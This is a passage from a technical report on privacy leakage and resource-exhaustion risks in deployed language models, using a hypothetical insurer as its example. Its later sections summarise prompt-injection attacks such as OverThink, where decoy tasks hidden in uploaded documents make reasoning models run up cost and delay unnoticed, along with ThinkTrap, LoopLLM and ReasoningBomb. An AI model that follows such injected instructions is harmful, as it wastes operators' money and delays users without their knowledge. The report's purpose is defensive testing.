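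The effect on waiting time can be smaller than these figures suggest. If the insurer's instructions are 3,000 tokens long and the provider processes 10,000 tokens a second, a separate cache adds 0.3 seconds to a customer's first message. The provider can reuse that customer's cache for later messages in the same conversation.

A better arrangement shares only the standard instructions and keeps everything after them separate. In the same model, this raised costs by just 1.7–2.5% and exposed no private tokens. The standard instructions need careful checking, because a customer's name placed among them would also be shared. *CachePrune* (2026) instead uses a detector to find sensitive passages and shares the rest, so it protects only the passages the detector recognises.

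An organisation that runs its own model can build the separation into the server. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the attacks to caches that look up entries by their text alone, and adds a secret value tied to the authenticated user. The insurer depends on its provider for this. Sun and colleagues found that a secret routing key for each customer stopped the sharing in all three of their trials with OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the key controls access. The insurer could also insert a secret marker for each customer after the standard instructions, so that no text after the marker can match another customer's. The marker adds about 20 tokens to each prompt. In some of the researchers' local tests, it also reduced correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 or 85, so the insurer would need to check answer quality.

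Padded timing delays cached answers so that their timing matches that of uncached ones. The provider still saves computing, but customers lose all of the speed gained from caching, and the delay is useless if a token count or a lower price reveals the cache hit. Hiding the timing patterns of speculative decoding also sacrifices speed. Carlini and Nasr found that one version of GPT-4 answered easy questions twice as fast as hard ones, and sending every answer at the slower pace would give up that gain. Padding makes more sense as a temporary measure while the insurer separates the caches.

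The software should check permissions before searching stored documents, and search only the passages that the customer may see. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends that every request carry the customer's identity and that every component check it. The check should take very little time compared with generating an answer, and searching fewer passages may even be quicker. Filtering after the search is worse, because if the five closest passages all belong to other people, the filter removes them and the customer gets an answer based on no documents, even though their own letter was sixth. Telling the model to keep other customers' documents confidential is weaker still, because the text is already in the prompt.

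## Reducing leakage of training data and checking that it worked

An organisation can reduce leakage before training by choosing the data, during training by limiting how much the model can learn from any one record, and after training by restricting what the interface returns. Earlier measures protect against more kinds of attack but are harder to change. If the insurer finds a leak in its finished classifier, it can stop showing scores the same day, but removing a claim from the training data means retraining the classifier.

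### Selecting and deduplicating the data

The insurer should first ask which letters and fields it needs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists suitable measures for scraped web data in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). These measures include setting precise collection criteria and excluding some categories of data from the start. After collection, a developer can filter out text with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers, or replace real data with synthetic data.

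All of this would work for customer letters too, but removing identifiers doesn't always hide the person. A letter about an unusual infusion at St Brannoc's in March could still identify the patient to anyone who works with her.

Deduplication removes repeated text, such as a claim that a clinic submitted twice or an old message quoted in a reply. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that if one sequence appeared ten times in the training data and another appeared once, models generated the first about 1,000 times as often. Removing nine of the ten copies therefore reduces the risk to far less than a tenth. They also found that models trained on deduplicated data were considerably more resistant to privacy attacks.

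Deduplication has less effect if the developer then trains on the same data several times, which made membership easier to detect in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues. Software that looks for matching text will also miss the repetition when a customer describes the same illness in 20 differently worded letters.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a training procedure that includes some randomness. It compares running the procedure on a dataset *D* with running it on *D′*, which is the same dataset with one record removed. The procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

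P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more or less likely one record can make any result. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

The limit on membership inference follows directly:

1. Choose a record and an attack, and let *S* be the set of trained models for which the attack flags that record.
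2. If the record was in the training data, the chance that training produces a model in *S* is the attack's true positive rate, *T*. If it wasn't, the chance is the false positive rate, *F*.
3. Putting these into the definition gives *T* ≤ e^ε*F* + δ.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attack works or how many queries it uses. As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes, anything done later with the trained model counts as post-processing, so it can't weaken the guarantee.

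The table shows the limit at a false positive rate of 0.1% and a δ of 0.00001. The last column is for an employer who already thinks a claim is as likely as not, and it leaves out δ.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate | Employer's 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.97% |

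At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the formula gives an upper bound of 298% on the true positive rate. The swapped version of the definition lowers the bound only to 99.97%. The insurer would need an ε of about 1.6 or less to guarantee the pass mark in its scope, a true positive rate of at most 0.5%.

An ε of 8 can still limit extraction. Suppose a random six-digit policy number appears in one letter. Without the model, an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it in one try. Training on the letter with ε = 8 can raise that chance to at most about 0.3%, though the limit is about 30% with 100 guesses.

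The right δ depends on the size of the dataset. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ and otherwise revealed nothing would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 40,000 claims and a δ of 0.00001, it would publish 0.4 claims on average. The insurer should therefore choose a smaller δ than the one in the table.

### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records and works out a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and so a large influence on the model. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes each step:

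1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each record.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a fixed limit *C*, shrink it to *C* without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation proportional to *C*, to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the batch size and adjust the parameters.

In a model with two parameters and *C* = 1, an unusual claim with the gradient (3, 4) has a gradient length of 5, so clipping reduces the gradient to (0.6, 0.8). A routine claim with the gradient (0.3, 0.4) is unchanged because its gradient length is only 0.5. Clipping alone doesn't guarantee privacy, because an attacker could still look for the unusual claim's remaining small effect on the model. The added noise makes that effect hard to distinguish from chance.

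A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps, then calculates ε and δ. Retraining adds to the total. If the insurer trains a new classifier every month on the same claims, with ε = 1 each time, simple addition gives a total of 12 after a year. More careful accounting can give a lower figure, but the insurer still can't report only the latest model's ε.

Large batches help because training adds noise once per batch, so there is less noise per example. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, used an average of about 518,000 text sequences per batch. If the insurer added the same amount of noise to batches of 4,000 claims, the noise per claim would be about 130 times VaultGemma's noise per sequence. Organisations with small datasets therefore tend to lose more accuracy for the same privacy guarantee.

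### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers whatever the developer treats as one record, which might be a claim, a letter, a fixed length of text or everything from one person. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) use "record" for all the values known to relate to the same individual, so a developer's "record-level" guarantee may cover much less than a record in that sense.

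*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. A long document can take up several sequences. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record.

If a person appears in *k* records, the limit for that person uses *k* × ε and a larger δ. For VaultGemma at a false positive rate of 0.1%, this gives the following limits.

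| Sequences about the person | ε for the person | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and the actual leakage may be much lower, but ε = 1 per letter gives no useful assurance to a customer with 20 letters. The insurer could instead treat each customer as one record by combining the gradients from all of that customer's letters before clipping. This needs more noise or more customers to reach the same ε, and it still doesn't fully protect someone whose illness several relatives have written about.

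Deduplicating before private training can also completely invalidate the guarantee, as *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed. Suppose the software deletes every letter that closely resembles another. If a new letter resembles 20 existing ones that don't resemble each other, adding it removes all 20, so a change to one record affects many others. If the insurer treats each customer as one record and removes duplicates only within that customer's letters, adding or removing a customer doesn't affect anyone else's letters.

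### The cost in accuracy

Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy: Google's newer Gemma 3 1B and OpenAI's GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
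| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

The developers also ran the usual memorisation test, which prompts the model with 50 tokens from a training sample and checks whether its output matches the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches in about a million samples, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested had some. With no matches in a million independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the match rate is about 3 in a million. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would make 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so that limit still allows about 390,000 memorised passages. The formal guarantee is stronger evidence, at least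 for passages that appear once in the training data.

In September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pre-training in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They found it less factually accurate than the ordinary Gemma models. They also privately fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. This fine-tuning is closer to the insurer's situation, although GPT-J is far from a current model.

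Each fine-tuned model wrote articles from given titles, and a program checked the articles' claims against Wikipedia. On articles about AI products that were newer than GPT-J's original training data, an average of 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, got 32.9%, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 seems to have taught it nothing useful about these subjects. Human raters also found that the ε = 16 model made more unsupported claims than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

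Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, didn't reveal the problem. The private models often had lower (better) perplexity but still made more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to recur several times before a privately trained model learns it, and that the model tends to make up what it hasn't learned instead of omitting it. The insurer should therefore test a private assistant on questions with known answers. Rules that appear in only a few letters would be safer in documents that the assistant looks up.

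In these results, neither ε = 8 nor ε = 16 guarantees a useful limit on membership inference at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but private training can reduce actual leakage by much more than it guarantees. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that none of five defences without formal guarantees could match well-tuned private training with an ε too large to be formally meaningful.

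*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that private training may be stricter than an organisation needs, because it protects against attackers who hold the parameters, while users of a hosted model see only outputs. This is a fair point about the insurer's chat page, but only if the parameters never leak and the insurer never passes the model on.

Private fine-tuning also protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security, because it may already have memorised personal details in pre-training. The insurer could protect its letters this way, but not the people whose details appear in the provider's pre-training text.

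### Hiding or rounding scores

Hiding or rounding scores needs no retraining and changes only what users see. In the earlier LiRA example, models trained on the infusion claim had average log-odds of 4 and the others averaged 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The employer sends one query and accepts a false positive rate of at most 0.1% on this claim.

| What the page shows | Chance of correctly flagging the claim |
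|---|---|
| Unrounded score | 28% |
| Score to two decimals | 10% |
| Score to one decimal | 0% |
| Label only | 0% |

When the page rounds scores to one decimal, the highest score it can show is 1.0, which covers everything from 0.95 upwards. About 7.4% of models that never saw this claim would also produce a displayed score of 1.0, so the employer can't get the false positive rate below that.

Hiding the score protects exceptional records much less. Suppose an examiner once paid a claim that almost any model would refer. Models that never saw the claim have average log-odds of −3.1 for "pay", while those that trained on it average 1, again with a standard deviation of 1. A model returns "pay" when the log-odds are above zero, which happens 84% of the time if the claim was in the training data and about 0.1% of the time if it wasn't. An attacker with good reference models could therefore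 identify this claim as training data from the label alone. Label-only attacks that send many altered copies of a record can expose other records.

Rounding the score shown on the page does not reduce leakage if the raw response still contains the full score. Showing only the label prevents honest clinics from telling a borderline claim from a hopeless one.

### Blocking copied text

An output filter compares each answer with an index of the training data and blocks or rewrites copied passages. The insurer could block any answer that shares a run of 50 tokens, about 37 words, with one of its letters. This would stop an exact copy of a long letter, but a 300-word copy with eight evenly spaced wrong words would pass with 97% of the customer's words intact, because no matching run would be longer than 33 words. A diagnosis or phone number in a newly written sentence would also pass.

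In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built a filter that blocked every verbatim copy of training text, but the model still revealed memorised text in altered form. Small changes to the style of the prompt were enough to get around the filter, and in some cases the original prompt worked unchanged.

A stricter filter could block shorter runs of matching words, or block matches even when a few words differ. It would catch more real leaks, but also more standard phrases and answers in which customers legitimately quote their own letters. The tester should count both correct and false blocks, using letters that arrived after fine-tuning to estimate the false ones.

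Filters can also create a new leak. Suppose the employer has a copy of an employee's letter and asks the assistant to repeat it. If the assistant repeats most letters but blocks this one, the employer learns that the letter was in the training data, perhaps with more certainty than LiRA would give. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that attackers could use such filters to recover secret keys from training data, even if the model hadn't memorised them. The insurer should test whether blocked answers differ from other refusals in wording or timing. A uniform refusal helps only if the assistant also uses it for similar letters outside the training data.

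The filter can't cover the provider's training data because the insurer doesn't hold that data. The insurer should run the extraction tests with the filter both on and off.

### Retesting the most exposed records

A classifier can meet the pass mark on average while a few people remain badly exposed. Suppose the attack flags 100 unusual claims 40% of the time and the other 9,900 training claims only 0.1% of the time, the same as guessing. It would correctly flag about 50 of the 10,000 claims, or 0.5%, so the classifier would pass. Aerni and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of privacy defences understated leakage by about a factor of ten, partly because they didn't measure it for the most vulnerable records.

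The insurer could retest its classifier like this:

1. Use the reference models from the LiRA test to rank the claims by how much training on a claim changes the model's confidence in it. Select the top 100.
2. Train 40 new classifiers without the defence. Leave a different random half of the 100 claims out of each, then attack all 100.
3. Do the same with the defence, and train new reference models that also use it, because an informed attacker would.
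4. Compare how often the attack flags these claims when they are in the training data and when they are not.
5. Rank all 40,000 training claims again with the defence in place.

The new undefended classifiers in step 2 are needed because some claims reach the top 100 partly by luck. Suppose the attack flagged the selected claims 60% of the time in the runs used to choose them, 40% of the time in the new undefended runs and 35% of the time with the defence. The defence then lowered the rate by 5 points, but a tester who skipped step 2 would report 25 points.

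Step 5 matters because protecting some records can expose others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues removed the records most vulnerable to an attack and retrained the model. Other records that had seemed safe then became vulnerable.

The same test can reveal a faulty implementation of differential privacy. Suppose the insurer states a guarantee of ε = 1 per claim, but for the 100 claims, the attack flags 40% of the cases where the claim was in the training data and 4 of the 2,000 cases where it wasn't, a false positive rate of 0.2%. Even if the actual false positive rate were 0.5%, ε = 1 would allow a true positive rate of only about 1.4%, so the stated guarantee can't be right. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) similarly recommends that developers with a formal guarantee still audit privacy end to end.

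For the assistant, the tester should compare the most easily extracted letters, along with planted test strings, before and after the change. A large fall in the average chance of reproducing a letter isn't enough if one letter remains easy to extract.

### When a model counts as anonymous under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, both "should be insignificant" for "any data subject". This assessment should take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

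An average result is therefore not enough. The Opinion lists differential privacy among the methods regulators should consider, but treats no single measure as conclusive. It says that output restrictions may make personal data harder to obtain through queries, but may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. It also says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

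The draft anonymisation guidelines of 7 July 2026 repeat that the risk need not be zero. They count an identification method as successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, but the result has to be reliable enough for someone to treat that person differently. In one of their examples, a method correctly infers one employee's salary, but it doesn't count as effective because nobody can tell which employee's. This reliability requirement is similar to the concern about precision in membership inference.

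The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference depends on a person's own data by comparing results from two versions of the model, one produced with that person's records and one without. Differential privacy and the retest above use the same comparison. An inference that both versions support, such as the earlier link between a drug and a disease, doesn't count as leakage.

The guidelines are not final, and the consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law could also change, because the European Commission has proposed adding a rule to the GDPR that information isn't personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), the Council reportedly dropped this rule from its version, and the outcome was still uncertain in July.

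The insurer would struggle to call its classifier anonymous if 100 claims still had a 40% chance of a correct flag, even though the model met the insurer's own pass mark. If the classifier fails the anonymity test, the GDPR continues to apply to it, so the insurer needs a legal basis for using it and has to respect the rights of the people in the training data. Failing the test doesn't make the classifier unlawful.

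## Testing how far costly queries can slow or stop the service

An attacker who learns nothing from a model can still use its interface to make the service slow or expensive. The older method is flooding, or sending more requests than the service can handle. An energy-latency attack needs far fewer requests, because each one makes the model do an unusually large amount of work. A limit on requests per account hinders flooding much more than it hinders an energy-latency attack.

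The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, covers both under "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to applications that let users run a language model excessively and without control. According to Sauter's *Beyond DoS*, this category replaced a 2023 entry called "Model Denial of Service". The new category also covers "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of an organisation that pays by usage.

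Queries that take a lot of computation raise the insurer's bill if its contract with the provider charges per token, but make policyholders wait if the contract reserves a fixed amount of capacity.

### Why the cost depends on the input

Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs that maximise the energy or time a model uses, in a 2021 paper. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that these inputs raised energy use and delay about 30-fold on language models whose internals the researchers knew. A single input to a commercial translation service raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

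Some queries use more energy or time partly because of how chips handle zeros. Many of the intermediate numbers in a neural network are zero, and some hardware skips multiplications by zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that an input that produces fewer zeros leaves less to skip. An attacker can look for such inputs without knowing the model, by repeatedly changing random inputs and keeping those that use the most energy or time. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) studied image models and derived simpler attacks that worked about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

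The insurer's classifier runs the same steps for every claim, so this saving is about all an attacker could remove. The tester can time several thousand ordinary claims, then time unusual ones, such as those with every field blank or every field at its maximum. An amplification factor above the pass mark of 2 would be surprising and would probably indicate a fault in the surrounding software.

The computation per query varies much more for language models, because each token of output takes a full pass through the network. The model stops when it produces a special end marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. A 20-word question that needs a 3,000-token answer can therefore take a hundred times as much computation as another 20-word question that needs only 30 tokens.

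Reasoning models add to this variation because they write out intermediate working before the answer. This working is often hidden from the user, but providers bill it as output. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways output gets too long. In "overthinking", the output stays relevant but continues for longer than is useful. In "unbounded drift", it strays from the task and may become repetitive until it reaches the output limit.

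### Costly work hidden in a document

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) attacked reasoning models through the documents they read. The attacker adds a decoy problem to a web page or file, along with instructions to solve it before answering the user's question. This is a form of prompt injection, but it aims to leave the answer correct so that the user doesn't notice the attack.

The best decoys were long tasks with many small steps that the model could check. Three models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model keeps checking and backtracking when it can verify each step and has less to explore when it can't. They then had another language model write variants of the decoys and kept those that produced the most reasoning.

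On five questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions, the strongest version of the attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o1 used from 751 to 13,555, an 18-fold increase. On 100 questions from another set, SQuAD, a simpler version raised the average 46-fold. Both increases are in hidden reasoning tokens, and response time may not grow by the same factor. In a single test on the ChatGPT website, the answer took 93 seconds instead of 11, or 8.4 times as long.

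The 46-fold figure also says more about SQuAD than about the attack. These are the results for o1 with the simpler version.

| Questions | Reasoning tokens without decoy | With decoy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, facts in short passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| FreshQA, general facts | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| Stories about where objects are | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
| Stories about assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 |
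| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |

The decoy added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens every time. The factor was highest on SQuAD because those questions normally needed little reasoning. If the insurer's assistant normally uses 500 tokens per answer, an extra 7,300 would give a factor of about 16. A tester should therefore report the number of tokens added as well as the factor.

The attacker in this design doesn't have to query the target. A clinic could put a decoy in its discharge letters, and patients would upload the letters without knowing about it. The patients would wait longer, and the insurer would pay for the reasoning. A vandal with an account could also upload such a document directly.

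### Models that ignore the decoy

In *ExtendAttack* (AAAI, 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed decoy is unreliable. They tested four models on 164 programming problems, adding a fixed decoy to each.

| Model | Tokens without decoy | Tokens with decoy | Correct without decoy | Correct with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 769 | 951 | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| o3-mini | 839 | 9,200 | 97.0% | 95.7% |
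| QwQ-32B | 2,823 | 8,988 | 97.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,413 | 7,540 | 97.6% | 65.9% |

OpenAI's o3 identified the decoy as irrelevant and ignored it. The two open models did the extra work but gave many more wrong answers, which users would notice. The attack worked as intended only on o3-mini.

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative that disguises some of the characters in the question itself. The model has to decode the question before it can answer, so it can't skip the extra work as irrelevant. On the same problems, o3 used 2,153 tokens, 2.8 times the normal number, and its accuracy didn't change.

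They were promoting a rival method, and they added the decoy to coding problems, where it is more out of place than in a long web page. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also got very uneven results with decoys in *ReasoningBomb*. When they tried OverThink on ten models, average output ranged from 58 tokens on Kimi-K2 to 31,498 on MiniMax-M2. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, so the insurer should repeat its test whenever the provider replaces the model.

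### Costly questions sent by a user

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that take a lot of computation to answer, using only the ability to query the model. Its program proposes a prompt, sends it, measures the output's length, and uses only that length to choose the next prompt. To keep the search manageable, the program adjusts a small set of numbers and converts them into words instead of trying every combination of words.

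In February 2026, Li and colleagues reported that the method reliably produced very long outputs on all eight language-model services they tested, with output limited to 4,096 tokens, and that finding a prompt typically cost between $0.10 and $0.50. An attacker could then reuse the prompt at five to ten requests a minute, which is within many services' rate limits.

*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lengthens a model's output by getting it to repeat itself. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it becomes more likely to write it again and less likely to produce the marker that ends its output. The researchers used the internals of models they had to optimise text that starts such a loop, then tested whether the text also worked on other models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, average output rose from 353 to 3,892 tokens, close to the 4,096-token limit. Some models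 were more resistant, and StableLM-3B averaged 712 tokens with a limit of 1,024.

The amplification factor of a loop depends mainly on the operator's limit, because the model usually runs until it reaches that limit. *LoopLLM* ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if more than an eighth of the runs reached the limit, so a 94% success rate doesn't mean that 94% of requests reached it.

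ReasoningBomb produces short questions that read like ordinary puzzles but make a language model reason for a long time. Liu and colleagues trained another language model to write these questions. As the questions improved, waiting for complete answers would have slowed training more and more, so they also trained a small predictor to estimate each answer's length in advance.

Across ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the questions produced an average of 18,759 tokens. Simple factual questions produced 1,158, and trickier everyday ones 4,267, so the increase was six- to sevenfold over the average for the two ordinary sets combined. Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, but this is output tokens divided by input tokens, and a legitimate request for a long essay would also score highly.

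Problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition produced 11,926 tokens on average, almost two-thirds as many as the ReasoningBomb attack. A limit strict enough to stop the attack would therefore also stop many honest people with hard questions.

### How many requests fill the insurer's service

Suppose the insurer has reserved enough capacity for 100 answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens occupies one of these slots for 10 seconds. Each slot can therefore handle six ordinary requests a minute, and 600 a minute fill the service. For other lengths,

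requests per minute that fill the service = 60 × slots × tokens per second / tokens per answer.

With the insurer's figures, this is 300,000 divided by the tokens per answer. The last column assumes that each account may send ten requests a minute.

| Type of request | Tokens per answer | Time in a slot | Requests a minute to fill the service | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 10 seconds | 600 | 60 |
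| Decoy that adds 7,300 tokens | 7,800 | 156 seconds | 38 | 4 |
| Factor of 46, no cap | 23,000 | 460 seconds | 13 | 2 |
| Factor of 46, cap of 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | 80 seconds | 75 | 8 |

Under the scope, the vandal has 20 accounts. That is more than enough to fill the service with resource-intensive requests, even with the cap in place, though too few to flood it with ordinary ones.

These numbers assume that nobody else is using the assistant. If policyholders send 300 ordinary requests a minute, they occupy 50 slots on average. If the vandal adds 30 capped requests a minute, those take up another 40 slots, which leaves ten free on average, so most policyholders notice nothing. At 50 capped requests a minute, the attack needs 67 slots, which brings total demand to 117. Only 100 slots exist, so the queue keeps growing. After ten minutes, a new request would wait about 100 seconds, far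 above the pass mark of 4 seconds.

A small increase in the request rate can therefore turn an attack with no visible effect into one that makes the service useless. A tester who stops at 30 requests a minute would report that the assistant copes well.

### When a long answer delays other people

The slot calculation treats each answer separately, which is roughly how current serving software works. Older software processed requests in fixed batches and waited for the longest answer in a batch to finish before starting the next batch. With continuous batching, the server gives a slot to a waiting request as soon as any answer finishes, so an endless answer ties up only one slot.

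Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how this affects the attacks. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used serving program, with LoopLLM prompts making up 50–75% of the requests. Other users waited only 3–5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. The researchers conclude that such attacks mostly slow the attacker's own requests.

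That conclusion holds only while the server has free slots and free memory. The server keeps the keys and values of every unfinished answer in memory, and these take up more space as the answer grows. A server with room for 200,000 tokens can hold 133 requests of 1,500 tokens each, but only 40 that have grown to 5,000. Long answers can therefore reduce how many requests the server can hold at once, in addition to occupying slots.

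Wang and colleagues designed their own attack around this limit. It fills the server's memory with long answers and then keeps it nearly full, so the server must repeatedly set aside unfinished answers and restore them later. Other users waited up to 742 times as long as normal for a first token. Results for the same kind of server can thus range from almost no effect to severe slowdown, depending on the test.

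### Longer outputs and actual outages

Most published results show that an attack made a model write more, and far fewer show that it delayed other users. ThinkTrap's summary says that the attack can cut a service's throughput, the amount of work it completes per minute, to 1% of normal. Li and colleagues measured that drop, and delays up to 100 times as long as normal, on their own server with 16 accelerator chips, not on the commercial services. Some processes on that server also crashed when it ran out of memory.

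The damage that ten requests a minute can do depends on the size of the service. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, they would occupy about 14 of the insurer's 100 slots. A large commercial provider would have many more slots, so an attacker would need many accounts to affect it.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time. When ReasoningBomb questions made up 10% of the traffic and answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long, the server completed half as many ordinary requests per minute. This setup exaggerates the delay compared with continuous batching, because each request waits for the one before it to finish. The attack questions also replaced ordinary ones, so the server would have completed about 10% fewer ordinary requests per minute even if the replacements had been harmless.

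Causing an outage on a public service would harm its users, so Liu and colleagues kept their tests small, as did Kumar and colleagues. The lack of an outage in their tests is therefore weak evidence that providers could withstand a larger attack.

Zhang and colleagues cite a real disruption that involved no attacker. They say that the Chinese developer DeepSeek underestimated the computing power its R1 reasoning model would need at launch, and that heavy traffic then disrupted the service. Their source, a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is poor evidence of the cause. Still, a sudden rise in legitimate use could plausibly overload a reasoning service, and the insurer's load test would also help it prepare for that.

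### Measuring the amplification factor

The tester should use an isolated copy of the assistant with the same model, output limit and reasoning settings as the live one. Because the provider hosts the model, the insurer has to arrange this with it. Load testing without the provider's agreement could slow down other companies' services and break the contract.

1. Replay several hundred real questions, and record the input tokens, the output tokens including hidden reasoning, the time taken and the charge. Their average is the baseline.
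2. Run candidate costly inputs through the same interface. These should include legitimate hard questions, long uploads, questions that invite repetition, and documents with unrelated work in them.
3. Repeat each input several times, because the length of the answer can vary greatly between runs.
4. Divide the average computation for the costly inputs by the baseline average. For documents, also compare each one with a clean version of itself.

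If the provider doesn't report how much computation a query uses, the number of output tokens is a reasonable substitute. It slightly understates the computation used for long answers, because the model attends to more text with each token it adds.

The average can hide the inputs an attacker would choose. Suppose that 70 of 100 candidate inputs produce the usual 500 tokens and 30 run to the 4,000-token cap. The average is 1,550 tokens, or 3.1 times the usual length, but an attacker would send only the 30 that produce 8 times the usual length. Some of these 30 may have reached the cap by chance, so the tester should run them again and use the new results.

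A factor of 8 meets the assistant's pass mark of at most 10. But the capacity table shows that eight accounts could still use all of the service's capacity, so the insurer also needs the second pass mark, for other users' waiting time.

### Measuring the effect on other users

For the load test, the tester replays ordinary traffic at the busiest hourly rate and adds compute-heavy requests in steps. At each step, the tester records how long ordinary users wait for the first visible word, how fast the rest arrives, and how many requests fail. Each step has to last several minutes, since a growing queue may look harmless for the first 30 seconds.

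The scope sets a limit on the median wait, but the median would be zero even if 40% of users waited two minutes and the rest got an answer immediately. The report should also give the wait that 95% of users stay below and the time the service takes to recover after the attack stops.

The tester also needs a control run that replaces the resource-heavy requests with ordinary ones. If 50 extra ordinary requests a minute cause the same delay, the service has too little capacity. If they cause no delay, the delay in the attack run comes from the resources each attack request uses.

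The test should continue until the waiting time no longer meets the pass mark or the attack reaches the full budget set in the scope. The most useful result is the number of requests and accounts at which the service fails. If the service withstands the attack, the report should state how many requests and accounts the attack used.

### Caps on tokens and time

A cap on output tokens puts a firm limit on the computation used for a single answer, whatever the attacker's method. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, with attacks making up 10% of traffic, lower caps reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

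| Output cap | Fall in ordinary requests completed per minute | Share of computing time used by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 49.8% | 64.3% |

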